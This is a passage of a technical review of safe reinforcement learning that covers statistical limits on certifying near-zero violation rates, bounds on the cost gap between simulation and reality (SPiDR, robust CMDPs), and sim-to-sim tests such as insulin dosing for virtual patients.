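A run of violation-free episodes cannot confirm that a policy has zero probability of a violation. After n such episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches 0. A claim of zero probability therefore requires a proof about the system.

### SteinGate's check on the distribution of costs

Chemingui and colleagues try to control the tail without estimating it directly. The designer specifies a reference distribution of episode costs, with an acceptable share of clean episodes, an acceptable share that reach the limit, and a preferred spread in between. During training, SteinGate then repeats four steps:

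1. It divides each recent episode's cost by the cost limit and caps the result at 1.
2. It measures how far these values depart from the reference. Too few clean episodes or too many at the limit increase this discrepancy, while a shift in the safer direction does not. For costs in between, it uses a kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how poorly a sample fits a reference without needing a formula for the distribution that produced the sample.
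3. It calculates a certificate, U = R + λD, where R is the risk under the reference, D is the discrepancy and λ sets how heavily the discrepancy counts.
4. If U is within a chosen risk budget, the next update increases reward. Otherwise the update reduces cost and ignores reward.

The updates come from CPO. The experiments used a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million training steps. The comparison included CPO, Sauté, Simmer and EVO, which fits a statistical model of extreme values to the highest costs. The table shows the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average reward in those episodes.

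| Method | PointGoal1: within limit | PointGoal1: reward | CarGoal1: within limit | CarGoal1: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 | 25.7% | 22.86 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.26 | 57.5% | 17.54 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 | 69.8% | 15.62 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 | 99.7% | 3.23 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 | 99.8% | 12.65 |

SteinGate kept about as many episodes within the limit as EVO and earned roughly three to four times the reward. This improves the trade-off, though SteinGate still earned about half of CPO's reward. The contrast with CPO probably overstates the benefit of controlling the tail, because on these tasks CPO often failed to keep even its average within the limit.

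The result also does not show near-zero cost. On PointGoal1, about one episode in 77 exceeded a cost of 25, and the agent was still learning during these episodes. Because step 1 caps the cost, an episode with 26 unsafe steps has the same effect on the certificate as one with 900.

The certificate also rests on few episodes, with only 16 per check on the goal tasks. If none of them exceeds the limit, the zero-failure bound still allows an exceedance rate of 17%. With 16 episodes at 95% confidence, Chemingui and colleagues' own error formula gives a margin of about 0.77 on the share of episodes strictly between 0 and the limit, which can only range from 0 to 1. When almost no episode reaches the limit and the measured risk is below the reference, the implementation replaces the Stein bound with the plain sample estimate, so the certificate gives no extra protection for a batch of clean episodes.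 SteinGate looks useful as a training method, but its certificate doesn't replace a large test of the finished policy.

### Searching for failures

Most episodes in a random test cover situations that the policy handles easily. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how inefficient this can be, using a simulated humanoid that started each episode in a random pose and had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need more than 300,000 episodes, longer than the entire training run, for a 95% chance of producing at least one fall.

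An alternative to random testing uses the failures of weaker agents. A humanoid agent fell often early in training, and the training process recorded which starting poses led to falls. A network trained on these records predicted the probability of a fall from the pose and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, the search draws many ordinary starting poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. It needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. In a simulated driving task, it needed 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

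Finding a failure doesn't reveal how often failures occur, because the search chose the hard cases on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where P(x) is the ordinary probability of starting condition x, Q(x) is its probability in the test, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1% of starting poses are hard, and that the agent falls in 1% of those and never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random episodes would produce one fall on average. If half the test episodes start from hard poses instead, the test produces about 50 falls. Each counts for only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate again averages 1 in 10,000, but with much less random variation.

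For the humanoid, this method took 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing took 510,000. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the roughly 3,100-fold reduction in finding a single fall, because an estimate has to cover every way the agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure.

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In a random evaluation of 500,000 episodes, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the evaluation could not distinguish between those 36. Using the guided estimator, the researchers picked an agent that was more than three times as reliable. This is direct evidence that policies with perfect scores can differ substantially in safety.

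The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may rate that weakness as low risk, and a limited test will then tend to underestimate the failure rate. A search that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same approach could select difficult arrangements of hazards and goals in SafetyPointGoal1, but its value would depend on how well failures early in training predict which arrangements make the finished agent fail.

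In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues extended the idea from starting conditions to the behavior of surrounding traffic. They trained simulated cars to make a dangerous maneuver at selected moments and to drive normally otherwise. Because most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash, the team removed those moments from the training data. On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle under test crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary 400-meter drives. Among the trained cars, it crashed in about 3 of every 1,000, and reweighting those results recovered the ordinary rate. The new method needed 91,000 drives to reach the precision that ordinary testing reached in 190 million.

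Feng and colleagues modeled ordinary traffic from recorded driving data and treated the model as representative of real roads. The reweighted crash rate is an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in that simulated traffic. If real drivers behave in ways the model lacks, the faster test converges on the same wrong crash rate as the slower one.

### Road miles and simulated steps

The zero-failure bound makes it hard to demonstrate safety on public roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to do so. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to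 cover that distance.

Because even a good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%. This requires about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes happen more often than deaths, so a few million miles can provide meaningful evidence about them.

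Driverless mileage has grown since then. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lists 20.9 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix in 2024, up from 0.074 million in 2020. The Drive's *Waymo's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute's study of Waymo's crash record covered about 50 million miles. That is less than a fifth of 275 million. Miles driven with different software versions also can't be pooled as a test of one policy, for the same reason that episodes from different training runs can't.

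Episodes are easy to collect in simulated navigation. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes contain a violation takes 3,000 clean episodes, or 3 million steps, which is one and a half times SafeDreamer's training run. Tomilin and colleagues trained each CRAX agent for 500 million steps, so on their benchmark the same test would add less than 1% to the number of steps. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would add about 6%. A laboratory that reports near-zero cost from ten simulated episodes could therefore provide much stronger evidence with little extra effort. A physical robot that completes 200 episodes a day would need 15 days without a violation to support the 1 in 1,000 claim, and 150 days to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

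But *p* in these calculations is the violation rate in the simulator. More episodes reduce the uncertainty about that rate but don't measure how the simulator differs from the real system. A million clean episodes would lower the upper limit on the simulated robot's violation rate to about 3 in a million, but would set no limit on the real robot's rate.

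## What theory says about the difference between simulated and real cost

An engineer can precisely estimate a policy's cost in the simulator by running enough episodes. To draw conclusions about a real robot, the engineer also needs to know how far the simulator's predictions can be from the robot's actual movements, and how these errors add up over an episode. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's expected return can differ between two environments whose dynamics differ by a known amount.

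### The simulation lemma

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply the lemma to cost. If the simulator and the real system use the same cost function, then

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Both J terms are expected discounted cost returns of the same policy π. The largest cost of a single step is c_max, so c_max/(1−γ) is the largest possible cost return. ε0 is the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of starting states, and ε_T is the total variation distance between the simulated and real dynamics. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a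 distance of 0.001, one can pair the simulated and real robots so that they reach the same next state 999 times out of 1,000. Tangri and Calliess average ε_T over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, so errors elsewhere don't count.

A mismatch in starting states occurs once per episode. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, an ε0 of 0.05 adds at most 5 to the cost return. Errors in the dynamics compound, because the robot continues from the wrong state and may incur extra cost at every later step. The later steps have a total discounted weight of γ/(1−γ), or 99, and the discounted number of steps at which an error can occur is 100, so if ε0 = 0, the excess is at most 9,900 × ε_T.

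| ε_T | Largest excess of real over simulated cost return | Maximum possible cost return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |

With an error of 0.01, the bound allows a policy with a simulated cost of 0 to have a real cost return of 99, so it rules out almost nothing.

A very low simulated cost leaves some room for error. A policy with a simulated discounted cost return of 0.1 would meet a limit of 25 on the real system if ε_T were no more than 0.0025. A policy that only just meets this limit in the simulator has no margin. Guaranteeing near-zero real cost is much harder, since keeping the real cost return below 1 would require an ε_T of about 0.00009.

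The bound is a worst case. The real cost would reach 99 only if almost every divergence from the simulator moved the robot from a state with no future cost to one where it incurs the maximum cost at every step. A robot that tips over inside a hazard and stays there comes close to this, but one that clips the hazard and drives on does not. If the expected future cost on the real system differed by at most 20 between any two states, instead of 100, the bound for an ε_T of 0.001 would fall from 9.9 to about 2. The lemma limits the difference in both directions, so the real robot may also turn out safer than the simulated one.

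The formula overstates the worst-case excess cost when the error in the dynamics is large. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derives a tight version that grows less than proportionally with that error, because a simulated run and a real run can separate for the first time only once. If the distance is at most 0.01 at every state, one can pair the runs so that they are still together after t steps with a probability of at least 0.99^t. Their costs can differ only after they separate, which reduces the largest excess from 99 to about 50. For a distance of 0.001, the largest excess falls only from 9.9 to 9.0.

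Benchmark scores need a further adjustment because they normally add up costs without discounting. If the distance is at most ε at every state, the excess over 1,000 undiscounted steps can reach about 500,000 × ε. A policy with zero simulated cost is then certain to meet the usual limit of 25 only if ε is below 0.00005, or one divergence in 20,000 steps. The factor multiplying ε grows with the square of the number of steps, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such compounding a major issue for learned models. Over the 15 steps that SafeDreamer simulates at a time, the factor is only 105, but the deployed robot has to complete the whole episode.

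The discounted bound is smaller partly because discounting gives late violations little weight. Spending the last 500 of 1,000 steps in a hazard adds only about 0.65 to the discounted cost return.

Nobody can calculate ε_T from the simulator alone, because it depends on the real dynamics. Tangri and Calliess use the bound to analyze how much real data their deployment test needs, not to certify safety.

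### Measuring the error as a distance

Total variation distance works badly for simulators that are nearly deterministic, as physics simulators often are. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot will stop at 1.000 meters and the real robot stops at 1.001 meters. The two outcomes do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the robot had stopped ten meters away. If this happened at every step, the bound would be 9,900 on a scale that ends at 100, even though the simulator is accurate to a millimeter.

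As and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance in their analysis of SPiDR. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is one millimeter. Small distances matter little only if small movements have little effect on future cost, so they also assume that moving the robot by a distance x changes its expected future cost by at most L_C·x. The number L_C is called a Lipschitz constant. Their lemma is

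$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W(\hat p_\xi, p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

Here ξ stands for the physical parameters of one randomized simulator, p̂_ξ for its dynamics, p* for the real dynamics, and W for the Wasserstein distance between their next states. The average over (s, a) is taken over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in that simulator.

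With γ = 0.99, an average error of one millimeter and an L_C of 10 per meter, the real cost return exceeds the simulated average by at most 0.99. If L_C is 1,000 per meter, that limit rises to 99, so the new bound is useful only if L_C is small.

A fixed cost of 1 per unsafe step is a problem for this assumption. A robot incurs a cost of 1 just inside a hazard and none just outside, so the expected future cost generally jumps at the edge and no finite L_C exists. As and colleagues assume a finite constant for every policy, but their Safety Gym task and four-legged robot task both use costs that jump from 0 to 1. The lemma therefore doesn't strictly apply to these tasks, though it may still be a good guide to which errors matter. Safety-Gymnasium's hazard cost suits the lemma better because the cost rises gradually from zero at the edge.

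L_C also depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies small errors. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relates the error after many steps to the one-step error and the rate at which the model magnifies differences. Suppose a simulator adds one millimeter of error per step. If the dynamics shrink existing errors by 10% per step, the total never exceeds a centimeter. If they leave errors unchanged, the total can reach 10 centimeters after 100 steps. If they enlarge errors by 10% per step, the bound after 100 steps is about 138 meters. A slow wheeled robot on a flat floor is probably close to the second case, while a legged robot about to fall can behave more like the third.

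### Randomized simulators with a shared error

Domain randomization hides high costs when a policy does badly in only a few simulators, because the usual constraint applies to the average. As and colleagues construct a small example in which it fails for a different reason. A system starts in a neutral state and chooses between two actions. Either action leads permanently to one of two states. In one of them, the system earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and in the other it receives neither. The real system is slightly more likely than the simulators to end up in the costly state. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.05 in this probability, the figures are:

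| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance of the costly state, real | Cost return, simulated | Cost return, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 49.50 | 54.45 |

The cost limit is 54.45. In the simulators, action A just meets the limit and gives more reward than action B, so training selects A. On the real system, A exceeds the limit and only B is safe.

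The simulators in this example are all identical, so the violation comes from an error they share, not from averaging over them. Weighting them differently or training on the worst of them would not prevent it. The construction by As and colleagues works for any positive error up to 0.25, so a policy that uses up its whole cost limit in training can exceed that limit in deployment even when the simulators are very accurate.

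### SPiDR's penalty and its guarantee

The lemma suggests a remedy. During training, one can add to each step's cost a penalty for the largest possible error at that state and action:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi} W(\hat p_\xi, p^*)(s,a).$$

Let π̃ be the policy with the highest average simulated reward among those whose average penalized cost return is at most d. As and colleagues prove that the real cost return of π̃ is also at most d. This follows because, by the lemma, the penalized cost in simulation is at least as high as the real cost.

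The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the penalized limit, that L_C is finite, and that the distance between every simulator and the real system is finite. The simulators and the real system must have the same states, cost function and starting distribution. The theorem applies to an exact solution of the training problem, which a neural network only approximates.

Neither L_C nor the distance to the real dynamics can be calculated from simulated data. SPiDR replaces the ideal penalty with a measure of how much the simulators disagree:

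1. It draws a batch of simulators with random physical parameters and runs the policy in each.
2. At every step, it passes the current state and action to a further group of *n* randomized simulators, and each of them predicts the next state.
3. It calculates the variance of these predictions for every component of the state, such as a position or a velocity, and adds the variances together. The sum is the disagreement, v(s,a).
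4. It adds λ·v(s,a) to the cost of the step. The weight λ controls how cautious the policy becomes, and is separate from the Lagrange multiplier.
5. It passes the penalized data to an ordinary CMDP solver, such as one that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the friction of the real floor is uncertain. The simulators' predictions will largely agree when the robot drives slowly in a straight line and disagree when it brakes hard at speed. The penalty discourages hard braking, so the policy tends to slow down earlier. In a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found that disagreement generally rose with the force of the action. For any nonzero force, disagreement was highest near the upright position, where a small push can decide which way the pole falls. SPiDR met its cost limits in six simulated tasks and on two physical robots.

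### From disagreement to real error

The guarantee holds for the ideal penalty, so SPiDR needs a reason to believe that λ·v is at least as large. As and colleagues show that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi W(\hat p_\xi, p^*)(s,a) \;\le\; C_1\, v(s,a) + C_2\,\kappa + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_4/n.$$

C₁ to C₄ are constants, except that they grow slowly with *n*. κ is an upper bound on how far the real dynamics, and those of each simulator, may be from the average over all the simulators. Drawing more simulators shrinks the last two terms but does not change κ, whose term As and colleagues describe as irreducible model mismatch.

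A large enough λ can also cover this term, because the proof assumes a minimum spread in the simulators' predictions. However, the required λ depends on κ, which cannbe calculated from the simulators alone. The proof measures κ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the real system can reach a state to which every simulator assigns zero probability. C₁ also grows as the minimum spread shrinks, so the result is weakest for nearly deterministic simulators, where total variation distance also failed.

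An error that every simulator shares produces no disagreement. Suppose a set of simulators randomizes friction but omits a 50-millisecond delay in the brakes. At two meters per second, the real robot travels 10 centimeters during that delay, which none of the simulators accounts for. The variance reflects only the uncertainty about friction. If the engineer measured the friction and fixed it at its true value, the simulators would all predict the same wrong stopping point, and no value of λ would add a penalty.

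In the two-action example, the simulators are identical, but v is still positive because the variance also includes the randomness within each simulator. It is 0.2475 for action A and 0.25 for action B, so the penalty is slightly higher for B, the safe action. But it raises the cost of both actions, which forces the policy to choose A less often. With λ = 10, the policy can still choose A about half the time, and its real cost return is 56.9, above the limit. With λ = 19.8, it has to choose B every time and is safe. With any larger λ, no policy meets the penalized limit. SPiDR can solve this problem, but only with a λ that depends on the unknown real probabilities.

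As and colleagues choose λ partly by experiment. They start with values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then test the largest on the real system and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They say the first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough, but choosing such a value depends on prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. SPiDR also needed a penalty tuned for each environment in Tangri and Calliess's experiments. The theorem is a good reason to penalize uncertain behavior, but confidence in a particular λ requires knowledge of the real system or tests on it.

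### Optimizing against the worst model

A robust CMDP replaces the average over simulators with the worst case over an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible dynamics:

$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_r^{p}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_c^{p}(\pi) \le d.$$

If the real dynamics belong to 𝒫, any policy that satisfies the constraint has a real cost return of at most *d*. This guarantee doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or a measure of disagreement. The constraint also avoids the problem with averages, because a policy violates it if its cost return exceeds *d* on even one simulated floor.

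Everything then depends on the uncertainty set, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines as containing all the probabilities that the transition function can attain. Researchers usually build this set by starting from a nominal model, their best estimate of the dynamics, and including every model within a chosen radius of it. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning under uncertainty, uses a set of this kind and divides it into levels of increasing radius.

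Most of these sets are "rectangular", meaning the worst case can differ for every state and action. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), this splits the calculation into small separate problems, whereas sets that link the states can make the calculation hard. But a rectangular set also allows the floor to be slippery wherever the robot brakes and sticky wherever it turns, although a real floor may have much the same friction throughout, so the resulting policy can be more cautious than it needs to be.

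Choosing the radius is difficult too. If it is too small, the set may leave out the real system, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses robust optimization to transfer policies to new environments, with rewards but no cost constraint. It assumes a known upper limit on the distance between the training and target environments. This limit could come from experts or a small amount of target data. Without that limit, the paper suggests a total variation radius of 1, which includes every possible environment and which it acknowledges is overly conservative. With a cost limit, this radius would be useless, because the worst case could place the robot in a hazard at every step after the first, giving every policy a worst-case cost return of at least 99.

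Some uncertainty sets exclude certain events however large the radius. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) uses a set in which every model allows only next states that are possible in the nominal model. If a wheel cannot lock in the nominal model, it cannot lock in any model in the set. In the paper's experiments with an inaccurate model, the radius was large enough to include the true one. An experimenter who built the true model can choose such a radius, but an engineer with a real robot cannot directly check whether the radius is large enough.

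Robust constrained problems are also hard to solve because the worst model for reward may not be the worst for cost. For example, a heavier robot might be slowest to reach its goals, while a robot on a slippery floor might run into the most hazards. As et al. describe two responses. Kitamura et al. rewrite the problem in epigraph form, which turns the reward objective into another constraint, and obtain formal guarantees of both safety and optimality. RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman, uses a risk measure that gives more weight to unfavorable models. It performs well on simulated robot-control tasks but has no formal safety guarantee. SPiDR is meant to provide a guarantee at a similar scale, but that guarantee depends on the assumptions about L_C and disagreement.

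### Harms that the bounds leave out

These results compare the same cost function in two environments, so a harm with no cost in the simulator, such as hitting the vase in SafetyPointGoal1, is also missing from the real cost return. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides a simulator's error into assigning the wrong payoff to the situation the real system is in and predicting the wrong situation. Tangri and Calliess's formula contains only the second error, because they assume the cost function is correct. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, likewise deals mostly with uncertain dynamics and known rewards.

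As Lobel notes, the general simulation lemma allows for errors in the reward function if their size is known, and the same reasoning applies to cost. If the cost function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the gap grows by at most 1 when γ = 0.99. But if the cost function omits a harm, the error can be as large as the harm itself. Allowing for an error of 1 at every step would add 100 to the bound and make it meaningless.

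The bounds also require the simulator and the real system to have the same states. In a navigation task, the state might consist of the robot's position and speed and the positions of the hazards, with no variable for a child who runs into the corridor. If the child blocks the robot, an engineer could treat the interruption as random variation in the robot's movement and include it in ε_T. But a cost function that depends only on the state variables would still assign no cost to the child's injury.

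These formulas assume that the real dynamics do not change over time. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as a limitation of their method. A robot's tires wear and its batteries weaken, so an ε_T that was accurate in the first month may be too low by the twelfth.

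## Tests that change the simulator after training

Any bound on a policy's real cost depends on how far the simulator's dynamics are from the real ones, and nobody can measure that distance without the real system. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a second simulator in place of the real system. They train a policy in one simulator, freeze it, and run it in another whose physics differ in ways they have chosen. These sim-to-sim tests are inexpensive and repeatable. A team can change one parameter at a time, run thousands of episodes and record every unsafe step exactly.

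A policy may score worse in the second simulator because it doesn't suit the new system, or because the new system is harder for any policy. Let S_j(π) be the score of policy π in simulator j, where higher is better, and let π_j be a policy trained in that simulator. Then

$$\underbrace{S_1(\pi_1)-S_2(\pi_1)}_{\text{measured drop}}=\underbrace{S_1(\pi_1)-S_2(\pi_2)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{S_2(\pi_2)-S_2(\pi_1)}_{\text{loss from transfer}}.$$

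Suppose a frozen policy scores 90 in the first simulator and 75 in the second, where a policy trained there would score 80. Then ten points of the drop come from the second simulator being harder, and five come from imperfect transfer. The 75 is what matters for deployment, but an engineer trying to raise it also needs to know the split, because better training can recover only the five points lost in transfer.

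### One simulated patient, then nine others

Insulin dosing is a hard test of this kind because a dose that suits one patient can be dangerous for another. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used 30 virtual patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Their equations for digestion, insulin absorption and blood glucose build on the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted for simulated trials. They made type 1 diabetes harder to control than in the original simulator, for example by doubling the speed at which patients absorb carbohydrates.

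Every five minutes, the policy recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of food. It observes 14 quantities, including the latest glucose reading, its trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It does not observe the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates, so two patients can produce the same observations but respond differently to the same dose. The simulator's own safety rules reject insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, normally block food when it is above 200, and enforce a minimum interval between doses. Any failures in the test occurred despite these rules.

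The study covered eight constrained algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Among the others, RCPO subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, CRPO alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost, and PCPO and CUP project each update back towards policies that satisfy the constraint. Each algorithm produced separate policies for three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. Each policy trained on a single patient for 5 million steps, in one-day episodes. At five minutes per step, that is about 48 years of treating the same person. The frozen policy then treated the other nine patients in its group for seven days at a time.

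Kwon and colleagues scored the policies with clinical measures instead of the training cost. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index converts each glucose value G into a penalty and averages the results:

$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big).$$

The penalty is zero at about 112 mg/dL, reaches about 7.7 at either end of the target range and keeps rising outside it. These are the averages over three random seeds:

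| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
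| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the study's standard for safety on the training patients, keeping them in range more than 80% of the time with a risk index below 5. On new patients, all seven missed both targets. For CPO, time outside the range rose from about three hours a day to five and a half.

PCPO's scores barely changed, but only because it had never learned to control glucose. The authors call this a training failure. A small difference between training and test scores is therefore evidence of safety only if the training score was good.

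Among new patients with type 1 diabetes, most of the errors were hypoglycemia (low glucose), which is more dangerous than hyperglycemia (high glucose). CPO had a hypoglycemia rate of 12.4% and a hyperglycemia rate of 0.3%, while PPO-Lagrangian had rates of 13.3% and 2.0%. The training cost had discouraged hypoglycemia by adding 7.5 times as much for each mg/dL just below the target range as for each one just above it. A likely explanation is that doses suited to the training patient were too large for patients who were more sensitive to insulin.

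### How much the diabetes result shows

The policies trained on one-day episodes but were tested on new patients for seven days. The study's appendix describes the training patients' results as covering seven days too. If so, the table's comparison changes only the patient, and the longer episodes do not explain the drop. The comparison does not show how much the longer episodes lowered both groups' scores.

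It is harder to rule out that the test patients were more difficult to treat. Kwon and colleagues trained no policies on those patients, so they could not measure how well a policy trained for each one would do. The agreement between the seven algorithms is limited evidence against this explanation, because they all trained on the same patients and would all do worse on others if those patients happened to be easy to treat. However, a run-time shield raised the time in range of most of the policies on the same test patients, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

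The table also doesn't show whether the policies broke the constraint they had trained on. That constraint, a cost limit of 100, was much looser than the clinical targets. Under the cost formula in the study's appendix, a patient whose glucose stayed at 200 mg/dL would incur a cost of 0.14 per step, or about 40 over a day. A policy could therefore keep a patient out of the target range all day and still meet the limit. Trained policies with a lower cost tended to have a lower risk index, so the cost probably rose on new patients too. But the table supports only the conclusion that the policies' clinical safety did not carry over to new patients, which arguably matters more than whether they met the constraint.

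Training on a single patient makes the test severe, because the policy cannot learn that patients differ and nothing in its training rewards caution about doses with uncertain effects. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients is scarce in practice. The test shows that near-complete familiarity with one system can leave a policy unprepared for similar ones. However, a developer with 30 virtual patients would probably train on many of them, and these results do not show how large the drop would then be.

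### Six tasks with altered physics

As and colleagues tested whether training on varied simulators solves the problem. They compared SPiDR with plain domain randomization, with nominal training in a single simulator, and with RAMU, which gives more weight to unfavorable models. Each experiment used five random seeds. The test simulators contained at least one difference that training had not covered:

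| Task | What produces a cost | What changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| CartpoleSwingup | The cart leaves its permitted section of track | Pole length, by up to 0.25 either way |
| WalkerWalk | Joints move too fast | Torso length, by up to 0.75 either way |
| QuadrupedRun | Joints bend too far | Torso density, by up to 300 either way; friction, by up to 0.95 lower; strength of the turning motors, from half to double |
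| HumanoidWalk | Joints bend too far | Friction, by up to 0.05 either way; strength of the knee motors, by up to 40 either way |
| PointGoal2 | The robot enters a hazard or disturbs a vase | Damping, by up to 40% lower; mass, by up to 5% higher |
| RaceCar | The car hits an obstacle or leaves the arena | Tire forces and detailed motor behavior |

The walking, running and balancing tasks come from the Real-World RL benchmark, which adds safety constraints and distribution shifts to a standard set of control problems. Most of the changes in these tasks are amounts added to the simulator's default values, in its own units, so readers can't judge how severe a change is from its size alone. A friction change of 0.95 matters far more if the default is 1 than if it is 5.

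Nominal training and domain randomization exceeded the cost limit in all six test simulators, while SPiDR stayed within it in all six. SPiDR's success shows that a safe policy existed in every test simulator, so an impossible constraint does not explain the other methods' failures. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four Real-World RL tasks, but on RaceCar only SPiDR met the limit.

The design of the tests explains part of why domain randomization failed all six, so the failures do not show that it is useless for safety. Policies that use up their cost limit in training have no margin for a harder test. In training, As and colleagues also deliberately held some parameters constant that they later varied. Randomizing the pole length as well might have produced a policy that passed the CartpoleSwingup test. The experiments do show that randomizing some parameters does not reliably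 protect against errors in others.

RaceCar is the most informative of these tests because its two simulators use different equations. The training simulator uses a simplified steering model that leaves out the forces between tire and ground. The test simulator includes them, so the car can skid only there. The cost depends on the car's kinetic energy while it is in contact with an obstacle, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost of a step of contact.

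As and colleagues also tested whether wider randomization would have been enough. They expanded the range of a parameter that controls how fast the car can drive, the throttle, from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9. Domain randomization still exceeded the cost limit with every range. This makes sense, because no throttle setting can make the training simulator produce a skid. They accept that a wider range could improve safety on other problems.

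None of SPiDR's training simulators included tire forces either, so its penalty could not account for them directly. But the simulators' predictions probably differed for fast driving, which is also when tire forces matter most. The penalty would give less protection against an error that affected slow and fast driving equally.

### The navigation task

PointGoal2 is the closest of the six tasks to the benchmarks behind SafeDreamer's near-zero scores. As and colleagues rebuilt it from Safety Gym to run on graphics processors. The test changes how the Point robot responds to its motors:

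| Parameter | Range in training | Range in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Damping of forward and sideways movement | 100% of default | 60–100% |
| Damping of turning | 100% of default | 70–100% |
| Mass | 100% of default | 100–105% |
| Strength of the driving motor | −0.2 to +0.2 | 0 to +0.1 |
| Strength of the turning motor | −0.1 to +0.1 | 0 to +0.05 |

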